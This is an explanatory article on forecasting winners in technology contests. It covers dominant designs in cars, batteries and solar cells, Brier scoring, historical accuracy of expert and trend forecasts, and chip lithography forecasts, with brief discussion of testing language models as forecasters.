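# Can language models help forecast which of several competing technologies will win?

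## What is a contest between technologies, and what counts as forecasting its winner?

Several technical approaches often compete to do the same job. Chip makers have had to choose between ways of printing circuits, carmakers between types of engine, and AI researchers between neural networks and other learning methods. Companies and governments commit money before such a contest ends, so they try to forecast which approach will win. Researchers have recently begun to test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can help.

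American cars around 1900 show how hard it can be to forecast a winner. American factories built 4,192 cars in 1900, of which 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 on batteries and 936 on gasoline, according to Gizmodo. Albert Pope, the largest car manufacturer before the turn of the century, concentrated at first on electric cars because "you can't get people to sit over an explosion", according to Invention & Technology's *Why Internal Combustion?*. Within two decades nearly every new car had a gasoline engine.

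A period like this is a *paradigm contest*, in which two or more technical approaches, called *contenders*, compete to become the standard way of doing one job. The *dominant design* is the approach that most producers and users settle on when the contest ends. William Abernathy and James Utterback developed this idea in the 1970s from a study of the car industry.

Scholars have not agreed on when a dominant design exists. Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, reviewed the empirical studies and found several definitions in use. The easiest to apply comes from Anderson and Tushman, two management scholars who studied about ninety years each of cement and glass making and twenty-four years of minicomputers. Their test requires one configuration, or a narrow range of them, to take more than half of new sales and hold that share for at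 least four years. Gasoline cars met this test by 1908 at the latest, assuming their share did not fall below half between census counts. Anderson and Tushman also held that a dominant design can be recognised only afterwards. Other scholars dispute this, but it follows from Anderson and Tushman's own test, which requires four years of sales.

Which technology counts as the winner also depends on how finely the contenders are sorted. Abernathy dated the combustion engine's victory over steam and electricity to 1902. He also named the V-8, which beat other combustion engines, as a dominant design for the 1930s. Both judgments can be correct because they concern different contests. Murmann and Frenken point out that no two products are the same at the finest level of detail and all are the same at the coarsest, so a forecaster has to choose a level and state it.

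### Four meanings of winning

A contender can win by having the best measured performance, by taking the largest market share, or by being the first to reach large-scale use. It can also lose on all of these and survive as part of a hybrid, a design that combines contenders. The car contest had different winners under different definitions of winning.

One way to judge a contest between technologies is by performance, such as a car's top speed. By that measure, the leader changed over time. An electric car driven by Count Gaston de Chasseloup-Laubat set the land speed record in 1898 at 39 miles per hour, according to Origins' *The Jeantaud Electric Car Land Speed Record*. A modified Stanley steamer took the record in 1906 at 127.66 miles per hour. A gasoline-powered Benz took it four years later, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why Did People Think Steam-Powered Cars Were a Good Idea?*.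 Top speed is also only one measure of performance. In 1908 the owner of a Studebaker electric with a top speed of seventeen miles per hour challenged the owner of a forty-horsepower gasoline car to a race through Philadelphia. The ten-mile course had twenty-five stops, to imitate a round of shopping and social calls. The electric car won by ten minutes, because traffic kept the gasoline car from using its speed and its driver had to crank the engine again after every stop.

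Market share gives a clearer answer, though it too depends on the date. In 1900 steam cars led the American market and gasoline cars were just over a fifth of production, so a forecast made in 1899 that steam would lead a year later would have been right. The Census Bureau's *Fourteenth Census of the United States* (1922) gives gasoline's share as about 86 percent in 1904, 95.1 percent in 1909, 99.1 percent in 1914 and 99.8 percent in 1919.

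Steam also has the best claim, though a narrow one, to have reached volume use first. The steam-powered Locomobile was the best-selling car in America from 1899 to 1901, and its maker built 1,600 of them in 1900, a large output for the time. But the claim holds only for a low threshold. If "volume" means ten thousand cars a year, gasoline reached it first, and electric-car makers never did, since they never built more than six thousand in a year.

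A losing technology can also survive as part of a hybrid. The electric car lost to the gasoline car, but the electric motor survived inside the winner. In 1912 Cadillac fitted an electric starter, which spared drivers the hand crank and so removed one of the electric car's main selling points. Few people would call a 1912 Cadillac a hybrid, so anyone writing a forecast question has to decide how much of a contender must survive before it counts. Later cars that use both a gasoline engine and an electric motor for driving are a clearer case. Rahul Kapoor, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Knowledge at Wharton that these hybrids gained market share much faster than fully electric cars did.

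Electric-car batteries show the same split today. Of the two main chemistries, nickel manganese cobalt (NMC) stores more energy per kilogram than lithium iron phosphate (LFP), at up to 265 watt-hours against 205 for the latest LFP cells, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026*. But LFP has the larger market share, with over 55 percent of the electric-vehicle batteries deployed in 2025. Carmakers had relied on nickel-based batteries for years, and LFP overtook them only in 2025, InsideEVs reported. A newer contender, sodium-ion, stores less energy than either but performs far better in the cold. Carmakers can also combine it with lithium-ion cells in hybrid packs, so it could easily lose the contest and still end up in a great many cars.

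Even "largest market share" depends on the place. LFP had a majority worldwide, but it met only a little over 10 percent of demand in the European Union, and its share in the United States almost halved in 2025. Because LFP first took a majority in 2025, it cannot become the dominant design by Anderson and Tushman's test before the end of 2028. LFP and NMC are also both lithium-ion batteries. There is hardly a contest between lithium-ion and sodium-ion batteries, because factories can make only about 1 percent as much sodium-ion capacity as lithium-ion capacity.

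In the three industries that Anderson and Tushman studied, dominant designs lagged behind the best-performing technology, and the breakthrough that opened a contest never itself became the standard. Three industries are a small sample, but this is reason enough not to treat a performance record as a forecast of sales, even though performance is easier to measure early.

### What a forecast has to contain

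One turn-of-the-century critic wrote of the gasoline engine that "this motor will not be a factor". However wrong that looks now, strictly nobody can score it as a forecast, because it gives no date and no measure of what being a factor means. In 1914 the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz predicted that a million electric cars would be on American roads within ten years. His prediction can be scored because it has a number, a place and a deadline, and it was wrong. But he gave no probability, so nobody can tell whether he was nearly certain or only hopeful. He also didn't really forecast the winner. Americans already had about 3.5 million cars by 1917, so gasoline could have kept its lead even with a million electric cars on the road.

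Forecasting a winner requires a full list of possible outcomes, including "none of these", which covers both an approach nobody has thought of yet and a contest with no winner by the deadline. Contests lack a winner at the deadline more often than one might expect. In Murmann and Frenken's review, aircraft had a dominant design only from 1933 to 1942 and motorcycles only from 1937 to 1949, after which designs became more varied again. New methods of lithography, the process that prints circuits on chips, have repeatedly arrived years late or not at all.

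Another possible outcome is a hybrid of the competing technologies. In solar power, crystalline silicon holds over 90 percent of the market, and perovskite, a newer class of material, is the challenger. In July 2026 the Chinese company LONGi announced a tandem cell, with a layer of each material, that converts 35.5 percent of sunlight into electricity, a record for its type, according to pv Europe's *LONGi breaks 35.5 percent barrier for perovskite tandem cells* (2026). A forecaster who lists only silicon and perovskite cannot assign a probability to tandems taking over and, if tandems win, will probably claim the result as a win for whichever material the forecast favoured.

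The forecast also needs a date and a *resolution rule*, the written test, including that date, by which a judge decides which forecast came true. Such a rule is hard to write because its terms can be ambiguous. One example is the question of whether solid-state batteries will be commercial by the end of 2027. The term "solid-state" covers a range of designs that replace the liquid inside a lithium-ion battery with a solid. According to the IEA, semi-solid-state batteries are already on the market, while the designs behind the promises of greater safety are still prototypes. The answer is already yes if semi-solid cells count, and much less certain if they do not. A good rule specifies which designs count before anyone makes a forecast. In AI, at least one public wager has such a rule. It concerns whether transformers, the neural-network design behind most language models, will keep their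 lead.

Finally, each outcome on the list gets a probability, and the probabilities must add to one. The outcomes therefore must not overlap. If a tandem could count as both "silicon" and "a hybrid", its probability would be counted twice.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the *Brier score*, proposed by Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Brier noted that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts, partly because they could not agree on a scale for how good a forecast was. His score is the squared gap between the probability given to each outcome and what happened, summed over the possible outcomes. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score.

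Suppose a forecaster in 1900 had given steam 60 percent, gasoline 30 percent and electricity 10 percent, leaving out the other entries to keep the arithmetic short. Gasoline wins, so the ideal forecast would have been 0, 1 and 0. The score is

(0.60 − 0)² + (0.30 − 1)² + (0.10 − 0)² = 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.86.

An uninformed guess that gave each of the three contenders a one-third chance would have scored 0.67, which is better than the forecaster's score. If steam had won, the forecaster's prediction would have scored 0.26.

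One score of 0.86 is not enough to tell whether this is a bad forecaster. If 60, 30 and 10 percent were the right odds, the forecaster would score 0.26 six times in ten, 0.86 three times in ten and 1.26 one time in ten. The average would be 0.54, which is better than the 0.67 from giving all three technologies equal odds, but it takes many contests for that advantage to show. Forecasters like this measure because exaggerating makes the average score worse. Claiming 100 percent for steam under the same odds would score 0 six times in ten and 2 the other four, an average of 0.80. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting the odds they actually believe.

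Most tests of language models use yes-or-no questions and a version of the Brier score that counts only the "yes" side. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* calculates it by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the probability of "yes", squaring the result, and averaging over all the questions. A forecast of 50 percent on every question scores 0.25. The same forecast scores 0.50 in Brier's original version, which also counts the "no" side, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

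A Brier score below 0.25 also doesn't necessarily show skill. If a contest with ten contenders is split into ten questions of the form "will this one win?", a forecaster who knows nothing about the technology can average 0.09 by answering 10 percent every time.

### The yardsticks, and the models

The 10 percent comes from a *base rate*, meaning how often an outcome of this kind has happened in comparable past cases. Any forecaster should have to beat the base rate first. Choosing the comparable cases takes judgment. A new battery chemistry might be compared with all new chemistries, or only with those that reached a factory, and the two groups could have very different base rates.

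*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. If newcomers win one contest in five, a forecaster who gives every newcomer a 20 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts don't help tell the winners from the losers.

A *crowd forecast* is the combined probability from many forecasters, or the price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar sells for 30 cents, the market's forecast is roughly 30 percent. A *superforecaster* is a person with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* popularized the term. Superforecasters are usually generalists rather than experts in a particular technology, and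 either group might do better on a given contest.

A *language model* is a neural network trained on a large amount of text, first to predict the next word and then to answer questions usefully. It will give odds on a battery chemistry if asked. Its *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, though a model with a search engine can find later text. The training data of every current model includes the outcome of the car contest, so a model that gives gasoline a 95 percent chance when asked to forecast from 1900 may only be recalling what happened. The cleanest test uses questions whose answers nobody knew when the model gave its forecast. Such questions are easy to find for elections or football matches, but contests between technologies take years, and few end in the months between a model's release and its replacement.

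## How accurate have expert forecasts of technology been?

Several researchers have checked large sets of old technology forecasts by experts and counted how many came true. The share that came true ranges from 14 to 89 percent, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a correct forecast.

### Whether a technology arrives

In 1967 the futurist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" before the century ended. Kahn's biographer called the book "the fundamental text" of futurology, according to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. For Albright's 2002 paper, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, a panel of technologists and futurists graded the list and judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, a poor result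 for innovations labelled very likely. If that label meant 90 percent, then even if exactly half had come true, the list would have a yes-or-no Brier score of 0.41, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent throughout.

Forecasts of military technology seem to have done much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 statements about the year 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including an adventure novel. About two years before 2020, ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as having arrived if any advanced country had a prototype that had passed its qualification tests, a company offered it for sale, or anyone used it, even experimentally. The average grade was 0.76.

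That figure depends on the rule for counting a forecast as correct. For the same 81 statements, the rate is 81 percent if a grade of 0.5 or more counts as a hit, and 89 percent if a forecast only had to point to a direction where research had advanced and was still attracting money. Kott and Perconti also dropped statements too vague to grade, which probably raised the rate, and deleted the forecasters' caveats, which probably lowered it. They did not count technologies that arrived but that nobody on their list had predicted, and they consider this the more serious gap.

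Japan has the longest record of expert technology forecasts. Since 1971 its government has polled experts about every five years on what science and technology will achieve over the next thirty years. The polls use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. Each topic is a possible development, such as "practical use of techniques that prevent cancer metastasis", and the experts estimate when it will happen. The first survey had 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149.

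Around 70 percent of the topics in those five surveys had come true at least partly by about 2009, according to Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011), a report for NISTEP, the Japanese government institute that runs the surveys. The Institute for Future Engineering, which works on the surveys with NISTEP, counted fully and partly realised topics separately in its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011). Twenty years after the first survey, reviewers judged 28 percent of its topics fully realised. For the fifth survey the figure was 10 percent, with another 58 percent partly realised. The institute notes that later surveys had more topics about a technology coming into widespread use, which are hard to grade and so are often judged partly realised.

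The same institute's newer review, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covered 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, and again found that about 70 percent had been at least partly realised. The topics even included 147 from the fifth survey that earlier reviewers had marked as failures.

Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, objects to counting hits this way because the forecasts influence what happens. Japanese ministries used the Delphi results when they signalled to companies in 1972 that they should bet on the fax machine. A forecast can also persuade a government to stop funding something, and then fail because people acted on it. This is a good reason not to read the 70 percent as pure foresight, though it doesn't show how many topics policy affected.

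### When it arrives

Forecasting that something will eventually happen is easier than forecasting the year. Yokoo's reviewers did not compare expected dates with actual ones, because the year in which a topic came true is often hard to establish. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared predicted and actual dates for 300 technology forecasts in a project for the US Department of Defense. It counted a forecast as a success if the event came early or late by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, but it would fail if the event happened in 1995, although Kott and Perconti's graders would have passed it.

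By this stricter rule, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer-range forecasts did. When forecasts missed, events came later than predicted about as often as they came earlier.

Mullins, a co-author of the 2013 study, applied the same rule in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The forecasts came from sixteen documents covering technology, population, the economy and energy. Mullins could establish what had happened for 435 of the 761 forecasts, and 152 of those (35 percent) succeeded. The success rate for technology forecasts alone was 37 percent.

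| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations listed in 1967 | 33 years | Panel judged it good and timely | Under 50% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts from the 1990s | 20–30 years | Available somewhere by 2020 | 76% (average grade) |
| Yokoo | Delphi topics from 1971 to 1992 | Up to 30 years | At least partly true by about 2009 | About 70% |
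| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | 1–10 years; 11 or more | Date right to within 30% of the horizon | 38–39%; 14% |
| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts | 10 years or more | Date right to within 30% of the horizon | 37% |

A forecasting method's measured accuracy depends heavily on the rule for counting a forecast as correct. Mullins found a success rate of 16 percent for forecasts that came from polling experts, nearly all of them from a 1964 RAND Corporation study that was an early use of the Delphi method. Japan later adopted the method, and its panels' success rate was about four times as high. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because reviewers in Japan asked whether a topic had come true at all, while Mullins asked whether it had come true on time.

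### What made forecasts better or worse

Accuracy depended heavily on the field, and forecasts about computing and information technology consistently did better than others. About 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computers and communication were correct, far more than on their list as a whole. Kott and Perconti found an average grade of 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, but could not explain why from their data. Albright argues that forecasters had a trend to follow because the cost of computing and communication was already falling steadily in 1967. That seems plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

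The Delphi panels were often too pessimistic about biology. The fifth survey had 46 life-science topics that experts did not expect before 2010, and reviewers judged 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics were realised that early. The sixth survey, in 1997, gave 2015 as the date for cloning livestock from body cells, but scientists announced Dolly the sheep, cloned in this way, shortly after the experts had filled in the questionnaire. Yokoo attributes such misses to the method, because a Delphi survey reports the median answer, which hides the views of a few well-informed dissenters.

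The evidence is mixed on whether accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. Fye and colleagues found a steep drop after ten years, but Mullins found no trend among long forecasts, with 34 percent success at ten years, 33 percent at eleven to twenty, and 36 percent beyond that. These results conflict less than they appear to, because Mullins had no short forecasts to compare with. The 30 percent rule also allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, so a constant success rate still means larger misses.

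In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it.

Forecasts that extended a numerical trend did better than those based on opinion. In Mullins's data, 48 percent of the trend forecasts succeeded, three times the rate for expert polls. The comparison is imperfect because half of the eighty trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population, and forecasting the growth of cities is different from forecasting the invention of a vaccine. Some of the RAND forecasts were also strange. One predicted that soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942.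 Studies that applied both methods to the same technologies provide better evidence for trend forecasting, and most of them concern cost.

### Extrapolating from costs

An *experience curve* is the pattern in which the cost of a product falls by a fixed share each time the total number ever made doubles. People also call it Wright's law, after a paper of 1936. In symbols, if *x* is the total output so far, the unit cost is

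c(x) = c₁ · x^(−b),

so doubling *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). With b = 0.32 that factor is 0.8, and a product that cost $100 after a thousand units costs $80 after two thousand, $64 after four thousand and about $51 after eight thousand.

Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, rather than with each doubling of total output as in Wright's law. The two laws give the same forecast when total output grows at a steady rate. If it grows 30 percent a year, it doubles about every 2.6 years, so a cost that falls 20 percent per doubling falls about 8 percent a year. The forecasts differ when output growth speeds up or stalls. Farmer and Lafond cite an earlier comparison of several forecasting rules in which the two laws roughly tied for best.

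Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far such a trend can be trusted. They ran a *backtest*, a test on questions whose outcomes the testers already know, by placing themselves at past dates and forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from the earlier data alone. Their model treats the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

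where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is that year's random shock. The forecast for τ years ahead is today's value plus τ times the estimated μ. Shocks accumulate, so the forecast gets worse with time, and the model also gives the rate at which it gets worse. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation K, and the forecaster has estimated μ from *m* past yearly changes, the variance of the error is

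K² · (τ + τ²/m).

The first term is the accumulated shocks and the second is the error in the estimated trend. When the trend is estimated from fifteen past changes, the typical error ten years out is about four times the error one year out. Farmer and Lafond then extended the model to let one year's shock carry over into the next, and found that errors for very different technologies, at different horizons, fitted the same distribution. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

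The random-walk model can estimate the probability that one technology will undercut another, which is as close as any of this work comes to forecasting a contest. Suppose a challenger costs twice as much as the incumbent and its cost falls 10 percent a year, while the incumbent's cost has no trend. Suppose also that yearly shocks to the logarithm of cost have a standard deviation of 0.15 for the challenger and 0.10 for the incumbent, and that twenty past yearly changes are on record for each. A forecaster who extended the trend line would predict that the challenger becomes cheaper in under seven years. The random-walk model gives the challenger a 36 percent chance of being cheaper after five years and about a 70 percent chance after ten, which leaves about a 30 percent chance that the trend-line forecast is still wrong at ten years.

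Expert forecasts of some of the same costs have been poor. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond mention vested interests and herding as reasons expert opinion goes wrong, but they recommend using it alongside extrapolation.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested expert and model forecasts on six energy technologies. They took cost estimates that experts had given in earlier years, generated forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws using only data up to similar dates, and checked both against costs in 2019. The models' ranges included the actual cost more often, and their middle estimates were closer to it for five of the six technologies. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did, which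 suggests overconfidence given their 2019 results. Six technologies is a small sample, and some of the expert ranges included the actual cost. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, Meng and colleagues decline to conclude that models are better in general.

Forecasts from models and experts both underestimated progress in almost every technology. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that projections of solar and battery costs in particular have often been too pessimistic. A forecaster who relied on either method would have underrated the challengers that improved fastest.

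Experts may be more useful when they rate a technology's characteristics instead of forecasting its future. Sievert and colleagues asked them to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, then used the record of similar technologies to convert the ratings into a rate of cost decline. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that, in tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. This matters for new technologies, which have no cost history to extrapolate.

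### Two records about AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), collected 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities. Most of the dates still lay in the future, so they compared the predictions with one another rather than counting how many were right. More than a third of the predictions gave a date fifteen to twenty-five years after they were made. Experts and non-experts gave much the same spread of dates, and both resembled the predictions that had already failed. This is weak evidence about any one forecast, since a person can copy the usual answer and still be right, but it suggests the experts knew little more about timing than other people did.

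The *State of AI Report*, a yearly survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich and colleagues, makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of 69 graded predictions, 57 percent succeeded, counting partial credit. Benaich and colleagues choose the questions and mark the answers, so the figure depends on how bold they wanted to be as well as how much they knew. It is lower than the 76 percent Kott and Perconti found for forecasts that looked much further ahead. Without a base rate for the same questions, a hit rate doesn't show whether a forecaster is skilled or cautious. Neither record shows much about whether forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate progress, though in recent years they have tended to underestimate AI progress.

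### From arriving to winning

These scores are for forecasts about single technologies, so a 70 percent hit rate on arrivals is no guide to the hit rate on winners. Several rivals can arrive at once. Someone in 1890 who predicted that steam, battery and gasoline cars would all be on sale in 1900 would have been right about all three without knowing which would win. But if four experts each back a different contender, at most one of them can be right about the winner, however well informed they all are.

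Kott and Perconti deliberately graded readiness rather than adoption because, in their view, grading adoption "unduly conflates technology maturity with market and competitive conditions". That is reasonable for an army that wants to know what an enemy could build, but market and competitive conditions do much to decide which technology wins. The old predictions Wise studied suggest that adoption may be harder to forecast than readiness. They were significantly less accurate about the effects of technologies than about the technologies themselves, and adoption depends on how people respond to a technology as well as on whether it works.

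The military list contains a few forecasts that contradict each other. One source predicted that neither ground vehicles nor aircraft would have laser weapons by 2020, while two others predicted aircraft with lasers that could destroy other aircraft. Forecasts about electromagnetic guns also conflicted. If the list contained only such disagreements, the hit rate could not have passed 50 percent.

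Japan's reviewers came closer to measuring how well experts forecast contests between technologies, because they recorded why topics failed. They attributed around 30 percent of the failures in the fourth and fifth surveys to the arrival of an alternative technology, although it is unclear from Yokoo's account whether this figure covers all fields or only communications. If it covers all fields, a rival beat roughly one topic in ten, since about three in ten failed. The topics that lost to a rival included a ten-gigabit optical memory card for digital books, which experts had expected to be in wide use by 1997, and a car navigation device with a fibre-optic gyrocompass. Even so, one in ten is not a base rate for contests, because many topics named a goal without specifying the technology that would achieve it.

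Solar cell forecasts show how much harder it is to predict which technology will reach a goal than to predict that the goal will be reached. The first survey, in 1971, included a topic on solar cell materials that convert more than 20 percent of sunlight into electricity. It didn't specify a material, and it came true. From the fourth survey in 1987 to the eighth in 2005, the topic was large-area cells with the same 20 percent efficiency made of amorphous silicon, which has no regular crystal structure. Reviewers marked it as unrealised, and the market went to crystalline silicon. In the ninth survey, the organisers asked about cheap thin-film cells with at least 20 percent efficiency, without specifying a material.

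Cost curves avoid some of these problems, since they compare rivals on one scale and yield a probability. But a forecaster who uses Wright's law has to know how much of each contender people will build, which is nearly the same as knowing which will win. It is also unclear whose output to count. A maker of LFP batteries may learn from every lithium-ion cell produced or only from LFP cells, and the two assumptions can give very different forecasts. *The structure of technological learning* documents this problem for electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen. Equally defensible assumptions led to materially different costs at the same learning rate. Farmer and Lafond's data on 53 technologies also probably omits contenders that lost early, because a technology had to last long enough to leave a series of prices.

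## What happened when experts tried to pick the winner?

The best evidence on whether experts can pick a winner comes from individual, settled contests in which people with money or a reputation at stake backed one contender in advance. Chip lithography has one of the fullest records, because engineers have been predicting its next winner since the 1970s and the industry has regularly published its plans.

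### How chip makers print circuits

A lithography machine shines light through a *mask*, a template of the circuit pattern, and a lens focuses the image onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. Chip makers remove the exposed resist, use what remains to shape the layer beneath, and repeat the process for each layer of the chip. Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, so chip makers want the finest lines they can afford to print.

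A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the finest line a machine can print:

line width = k₁ · λ / NA.

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures the size of the lens, and k₁ is a constant that depends on the resist and the optics. Engineers can therefore shorten the wavelength, enlarge the lens or lower k₁. But enlarging the lens reduces the depth of focus, which is the distance over which the image stays sharp. This depth equals k₂ · λ / NA², so it shrinks in proportion to the square of NA.

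For decades chip factories used optical lithography, which prints patterns with visible or ultraviolet light, and moved to ever shorter wavelengths. Two early competitors were X-ray lithography and electron-beam lithography. X-ray lithography used wavelengths of about one nanometre. It had no lens to shrink the image, so the pattern on the mask had to be as small as the finished one, and it needed a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator, as its source. Electron-beam lithography draws the pattern with electrons, and researchers had used it to make a 10-nanometre feature by 1963. But the method is slow because electrons repel one another, which limits how many a beam can carry without blurring.

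Two later contenders stayed closer to what factories already had. The first was 157-nanometre light, the next step down from the 193-nanometre lasers that factories were adopting around 2003. It needed lenses of calcium fluoride, which suppliers struggled to make cheaply and well. The second, 193-nanometre immersion, kept the existing laser and put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The water shortens the light's wavelength to about 134 nanometres, which is less than 157. Engineers express this gain as a larger NA. With k₁ at 0.3, a lens in air can't print lines finer than about 58 nanometres, because its NA can't exceed 1. In water an NA of 1.3 is possible, which lowers the limit to about 45 nanometres.

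Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres. Air and ordinary lenses absorb it, so a machine that uses it has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors, each of which reflects only about 70 percent of the light. After eight mirrors, about 6 percent is left. The machine produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser. Paul McLellan, who described the process on the industry site SemiWiki, called it "a Rube Goldberg technology".

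### Forecasts that optical lithography was finished

In 1977, experts began to predict the end of optical lithography with confidence, as Henderson (1994) recounts in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*. Chip makers wanted a depth of focus three times the line width. Using the two formulas above, with k₁ at 1.0 and k₂ at 0.5, experts calculated that this ruled out any lens with an NA much above 0.167. They also doubted that factories could use wavelengths shorter than about 240 nanometres, which limited line widths to about 1.4 micrometres (0.24 / 0.167). They expected X-ray or electron-beam machines to take over by the end of the decade.

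The experts calculated the limit correctly, but the values they used changed. During the 1980s lens makers reached apertures that experts had thought impossible, and chip makers learned to work with a shallower depth of focus. Better resists and more skilled users brought k₁ down to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories. By 1994 the supposed limit had fallen to 0.2 micrometres. IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography by then, and a trade magazine had called X-rays "Optical's Heir" in 1982. Henderson understood why these forecasts kept failing, but her paper also includes a forecast that later failed. Experts in 1994 thought 0.2 micrometres was the real limit, so leading-edge factories would have to abandon optical lithography within three or four years.

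In *Marching of the microlithography horses* (2007), Burn Lin, an engineer at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, looked back at his own forecasts. In 1987 he had written that a resolution of 180 nanometres was "not impossible", which sounded very aggressive at the time. By 2007 he considered that forecast too pessimistic. He hadn't foreseen that chip makers would learn to polish wafers flat, which cut the depth of focus they needed from 650 nanometres to under 200. His next forecast, of 130 nanometres, was also too pessimistic.

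In all these errors, experts underrated the method already in use. Pease (2005), in *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it*, concluded that a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one to displace it. He correctly forecast that nothing would displace optical lithography in mainstream chip making within a decade, and that engineers could stretch it to 10-nanometre features. But he was wrong to call it irrational to keep working on EUV.

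### What the industry planned

The industry's plans are a better test than individual opinions, because companies used them to decide what to develop. When toolmakers began work on 193-nanometre machines in the 1990s, experts expected another technology to replace them by 2006, according to IEEE Spectrum (2004). The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001), a fifteen-year plan known as ITRS, called for factories to move from a wavelength of 248 nanometres to 193 and then 157. Under the plan, the 45-nanometre generation, due in 2010, would be beyond optical lithography, so chip makers would need EUV or a form of electron-beam printing that projects a whole pattern through a mask. The plan listed ways to extend optical lithography, but immersion wasn't among them.

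Two years later, in the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition* (2003), the planners postponed the end of optical lithography by one generation, to 32 nanometres in 2013. For the 45-nanometre generation they listed six options, including 157-nanometre light, 193-nanometre immersion, EUV and two electron methods. They dropped X-ray and ion-beam projection but added immersion and imprint lithography (which stamps the pattern), so the list got no shorter. They thought immersion involved "perhaps the most significant decision" and warned that the industry couldn't afford to develop every option at once.

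The 157-nanometre machines never went into volume production. Companies had invested billions in them when Intel announced in May 2003 that it would skip them and use 193-nanometre light for its 2007 generation, as Berniker (2003) reported in *Intel Skipping Over Lithography Tool Generation*. Immersion continued past 45 nanometres. By 2016 factories were combining it with several exposures and heavy computation to print features of roughly 10 nanometres, about one-twentieth of the wavelength. "Nobody predicted this," wrote Flagello, who worked for the lithography machine maker Nikon, in *Forecasting Optical Lithography*. That is a little too strong, since Pease had named the same figure in 2005, but it is true of the official plans.

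### The January 2004 forum

International SEMATECH, a consortium of chip makers, held a meeting in Los Angeles on 28 and 29 January 2004 to settle which method to use next. More than 350 people from about 120 companies considered seven main contenders and selected 193-nanometre immersion as the most likely method for leading-edge chips from 2007 to 2009, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Litho forum pushes immersion*. In a separate survey at the meeting, participants said that 157-nanometre machines could be in manufacturing in 2008 or 2009, and that EUV could be ready as early as 2009.

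The forum was right about immersion. Chip makers brought it into production in those years, and it became the standard method for the most demanding layers of advanced chips. But EUV took about ten years longer than the survey suggested.

The forecast "as early as 2009" is hard to call wrong because it gives only the earliest date. But companies at the forum had made firmer plans. Nikon expected to have EUV machines for volume production by 2008, ASML planned a volume system for 2009, and Peter Silverman of Intel presented a schedule in which EUV would be ready for manufacturing that year. A Nikon representative saw "no major hurdles". IEEE Spectrum, reporting on the forum, was more cautious and suggested that EUV might slip to 2012 if the industry adopted immersion, but even that date was several years too early.

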